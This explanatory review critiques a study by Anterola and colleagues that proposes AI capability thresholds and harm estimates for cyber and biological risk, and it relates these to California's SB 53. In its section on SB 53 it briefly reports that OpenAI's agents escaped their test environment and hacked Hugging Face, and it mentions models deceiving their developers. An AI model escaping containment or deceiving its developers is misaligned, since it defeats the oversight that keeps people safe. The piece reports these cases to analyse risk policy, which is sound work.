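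They aimed to find minimum thresholds that all AI companies could share. Companies promise extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but they define thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold describes a result, additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered no cyber rule.

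The companies' wording is much more similar for biology. All three have a lower threshold that describes help for people with limited training or resources, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a model provides that help.

### A threshold based on one completed attack

The proposed cyber threshold is the lowest in a planned series. It would require stronger safeguards for any model that sometimes completes The Last Ones using up to 100 million tokens. Testers would set the control program and the number of runs in advance.

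Anterola and colleagues' rule applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. This is meant to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result, but one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a 95% interval that starts at 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the range 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests. Requiring a lower end above 1% would be better, since a model would then need two completions in ten runs.

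Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets. The researchers don't give values for these thresholds, but they think AI has already reached the first one for open-source software, where one system found 203 previously unknown flaws.

The researchers would keep the lowest threshold even if the $67.9 billion harm estimate turned out to be wrong. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so they treat the first completion as a change in what AI can do. Basing the threshold on completion is sensible, because testers can observe a completed attack but not the estimated harm.

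But it also means that crossing the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. In the researchers' model, AI that never completes the range already adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, and AI that completes it in two of ten attempts adds $55.9 billion, only 12% more. A company that cared about total harm would have needed safeguards well before its model crossed the threshold.

### Ten attack types fitted to a total

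For the dollar estimate, Anterola and colleagues start with GovAI's figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime and divide it among ten types of attack. The last column shows what Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it.

| Attack type | Attempts a year | Success probability | Harm per success | Baseline harm (billions) | Added by AI (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 | $19.2 |
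| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40 | $7.2 |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 | $15.0 |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55 | $8.25 |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 | $12.0 |
| Data theft from large companies | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50 | $6.0 |
| Unknown flaws used against well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25 | $0.06 |
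| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 | $0.18 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 | $0.01 |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 | under $0.01 |
| Total | | | | $500 | $67.9 |

The researchers say they chose the values so that the rows would add up to $500 billion. They warn that no row is an independent estimate and that the large share for phishing and similar crimes is a modelling choice.

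How a row's total splits into factors affects the estimate of the harm AI adds. In the phishing row, AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of these succeed. If the same $80 billion baseline came from 160 million attempts with a 5% success probability, AI would add 32 million attempts instead of 16 million, and the added harm would double to $38.4 billion.

The table's rows also don't match the parts of GovAI's estimate. The eight types of attack aimed mainly at organisations add up to $380 billion, while GovAI's figure for businesses, scaled up to cover the whole economy, was about $200 billion. Another $100 billion of GovAI's total is spending on security, which no row represents. Anterola and colleagues call the total an order-of-magnitude anchor, and it can hardly be more precise than that.

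### Two routes to a success probability

The researchers use two methods to estimate the probability that a break-in at a large company succeeds. The first multiplies the chances of success at each step, taken from SaferAI's ransomware model, and gives 0.084. (The ransomware model itself gives 0.064 because it has two more steps.) The second uses The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts, and gives 0.60. The researchers say that both methods estimate the same quantity and note that the results differ about sevenfold, but they don't resolve the conflict. They use 0.60 for the harm estimate. Using 0.084 would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

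Some gap is to be expected because The Last Ones has no active defenders. The conflict with the baseline is more serious. The step values describe attacks without AI, so their product should match the baseline success probability in the table, which is 50% for large companies, but it is only a sixth of that. The researchers multiply step values for six attack types in all, and the results agree with the table only for phishing and business email fraud.

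| Attack type | Baseline success in the table | Product of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 10% | 10% |
| Business email fraud | 17% | 16.8% |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 20% | 3.7% |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50% | 8.4% |
| Unknown flaws used against well-defended targets | 20% | 1.4% |
| National-scale compromise | 10% | 0.4% |

Using the step products in these six rows and changing nothing else would cut the baseline from $500 billion to about $340 billion. A modeller could get back to $500 billion by raising the number of attempts or the harm per success, and the model contains no data that would rule out either change.

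Anterola and colleagues tested how much the 0.084 figure depends on two of the steps, spreading through the network and sending the data out. Plausible changes to both gave values between about 0.05 and 0.12, a range far too small to close either gap.

### The sum counts only added attempts

The $67.9 billion covers only the attempts that AI adds. In the phishing row, 16 million extra attempts with a 12% success probability produce 1.92 million successes, which cost $19.2 billion. The success probability of the 80 million existing attempts stays at 10%.

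If existing attackers also reached a 12% success rate, 11.52 million of the 96 million attempts would succeed, costing $115.2 billion. Subtracting the $80 billion baseline leaves $35.2 billion of added harm, almost twice the published figure. Doing the same calculation for all six attack types in which AI raises the success probability brings the total to about $164 billion.

The researchers state in an appendix that the AI success rates apply only to the added attempts. This assumption makes sense for the most difficult attacks, where AI might attract beginners who mostly fail, while experienced hackers do no worse than before. It is harder to defend for phishing, because the people behind the existing 80 million attempts can use the same AI. The researchers' general formula, harm with AI minus harm without it, would include the gains those people make.

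Other choices push the figure up, such as leaving out defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from the first four rows, where the researchers think defenders' AI is most mature. If defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm in those rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. These two corrections alone give a range of about $31 billion to $164 billion, without accounting for the tenfold uncertainty in GovAI's total. The researchers didn't run a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertainties.

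The researchers' only strong claim about the amount is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year. This is probably true, since the published method gives $13.6 billion even with the lowest value in GovAI's range. But $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any noticeable effect of AI on crime would exceed it, and nobody could detect so small an increase in the records. The researchers also estimate how the harm would change if a company released a model for download or gave access only to vetted customers, but they had no measurements for those adjustments.

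### Why there is no biological figure

The biological chain has six stages, from planning through obtaining and preparing an agent to releasing it and avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues give no values for the number of attempts or the deaths per attack, and they don't calculate a success probability.

One reason is that nobody has observed a complete attack of the kind the biological models describe. Biological modellers therefore have to rely on experts to estimate how often an imaginary attacker would get past a step, whereas cyber modellers can ask how often real attackers do.

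There is also no suitable test. The researchers want one that leading models haven't already mastered, that people outside the company have validated, and that covers the whole attack. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed experiments, meets the first two conditions but covers only one stage. The best AI score on it is about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. Models have already mastered an older set of questions about planning. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole attack, but no other company runs them and outsiders can't repeat them.

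The Last Ones doesn't fully meet these conditions either. It leaves out the break-in, and the researchers note in their own assessment that it has not yet been independently replicated. Leading models may also complete it reliably by now, since GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder AISI range in all 12 runs. The cyber test's advantage is that it gives a completion rate for a long sequence of steps.

The third reason is the physical work. AI can help most with planning, which depends mainly on information, while later stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. If those stages stay difficult, even perfect help with planning may raise the chance of a complete attack only a little.

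The researchers caution that attackers have more than one way through two of the stages, so a model that gives each stage a single low probability will underestimate an attacker's chances. They add that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design could turn some of the physical work into a problem that AI can solve. They therefore treat the physical barriers as something that may not last and should be monitored.

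They describe a possible biological threshold. Experts would estimate AI's uplift at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set value, such as a doubling of the success probability, and the uplift was concentrated in the physical stages.

If the percentile condition were the only one, uncertainty could easily satisfy it. Suppose the experts' central estimate is that AI makes no difference, with a 90% interval from a third of the baseline to three times it. Under the usual lognormal distribution, the 90th percentile is then about 2.35 times the baseline, which is above the limit. Such a rule would be cautious, but better evidence could mean it was no longer met, even if the AI had not changed. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing expert estimates,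 with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two domains is "one of kind, not degree". They argue that in cyber, analysts can base estimates of all three factors on observed frequencies and use data to correct a wrong estimate, whereas nobody can observe any of the three in biology.

The first part of the argument doesn't fit their own cyber model. None of the 30 baseline values in their table counts attacks, successes or losses. They mention records of software flaws as an anchor, but those records don't count attacks, and completing a simulated range isn't the same as succeeding against a company. They could have filled in a biological table in the same way, with plausible values and a warning. Righetti's epidemic model had already done something similar, using official statistics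 for the number of people with relevant degrees.

Such a table would have lacked a measured total. GovAI's range for cybercrime losses is tenfold, while the range for expected deaths in Righetti's model is about 250-fold. On the evidence the models use, the difference between cyber and biological risk is one of degree, though a large one.

The part about correcting mistakes is much stronger, and the cyber table provides an example. Its last row implies 1.2 successful attacks a year that cost $10 billion each, and the row above it implies six a year at $3 billion. NotPetya is the only well-documented attack that came close to $10 billion, and nothing similar happened in the next eight years. At the table's rate, the chance of eight years without a $10 billion attack would be less than 1 in 10,000. A modeller can therefore tell from the news that the last row is wrong, unless most of this damage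 is hidden, as the cost of espionage might be.

The historical record is a much weaker check on biological models. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but 30 years without an epidemic caused by an attack rule out only rates above about 10% a year, at the 95% level. That limit is more than 60 times Righetti's 0.15%.

So the claim holds when comparing everyday cybercrime with epidemics, as long as it refers to what data could eventually correct. It fits the $10 billion attacks at the bottom of the cyber table less well. Researchers can learn from the record that these attacks are rarer than the model assumes, but it contains too few of them to determine whether AI has doubled their probability of success.

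### One incident, 50 deaths or $1 billion

The $1 billion reference comes from SB 53, a law on advanced AI that California passed in September 2025. Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so its definitions matter outside California.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large AI companies to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons only if the model provides expert-level help, and cyberattacks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight.

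Anterola and colleagues rightly warn that a model can add more than $1 billion a year in harm without meeting this definition. The annual total of $67.9 billion is 68 times the legal figure, but most of it comes from crimes that cost victims between $10,000 and $550,000 each. Only the last two rows of the cyber table have an average harm above $1 billion per success, and AI adds about $10 million a year to those rows, or roughly one extra attack every 380 years. Some attacks through suppliers would also exceed $1 billion, since individual losses vary around the average of $500 million.

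The requirement that a model act without oversight excludes even more. A ransomware attack in which a criminal directs an AI system is part of the harm in the risk chain but may fall outside the law's clause on cyberattacks. An attack by AI acting alone can also be too small to count. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but that California decided the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

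In biology the mismatch is reversed. An attack that kills 51 people meets the law's definition if the AI gave expert-level help. Righetti's model covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, about 200 times as many, and it leaves out agents that don't spread between people. A company that used such a model to comply with SB 53 would miss smaller attacks, which are probably easier to carry out. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their proposed biological threshold, which focuses on mass-casualty attacks because the companies' own thresholds do.

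The law sets separate limits for deaths and dollars, which avoids converting one into the other. Anterola and colleagues also keep the two separate and measure biological harm in deaths, because any conversion rate would be open to dispute. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $710 million, so the law's two limits are of similar size.

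At that rate, the 12,000 additional deaths a year in Righetti's AI scenario would amount to a loss of about $170 billion, two and a half times the cyber figure. But this compares losses from millions of crimes every year with a rise of less than one percentage point in the annual chance of an epidemic.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anterola and colleagues hope the reports will improve future estimates. Companies must report harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A gang's use of AI to send more phishing emails fits none of these categories, so the reports won't cover most of the crimes that make up the $67.9 billion.
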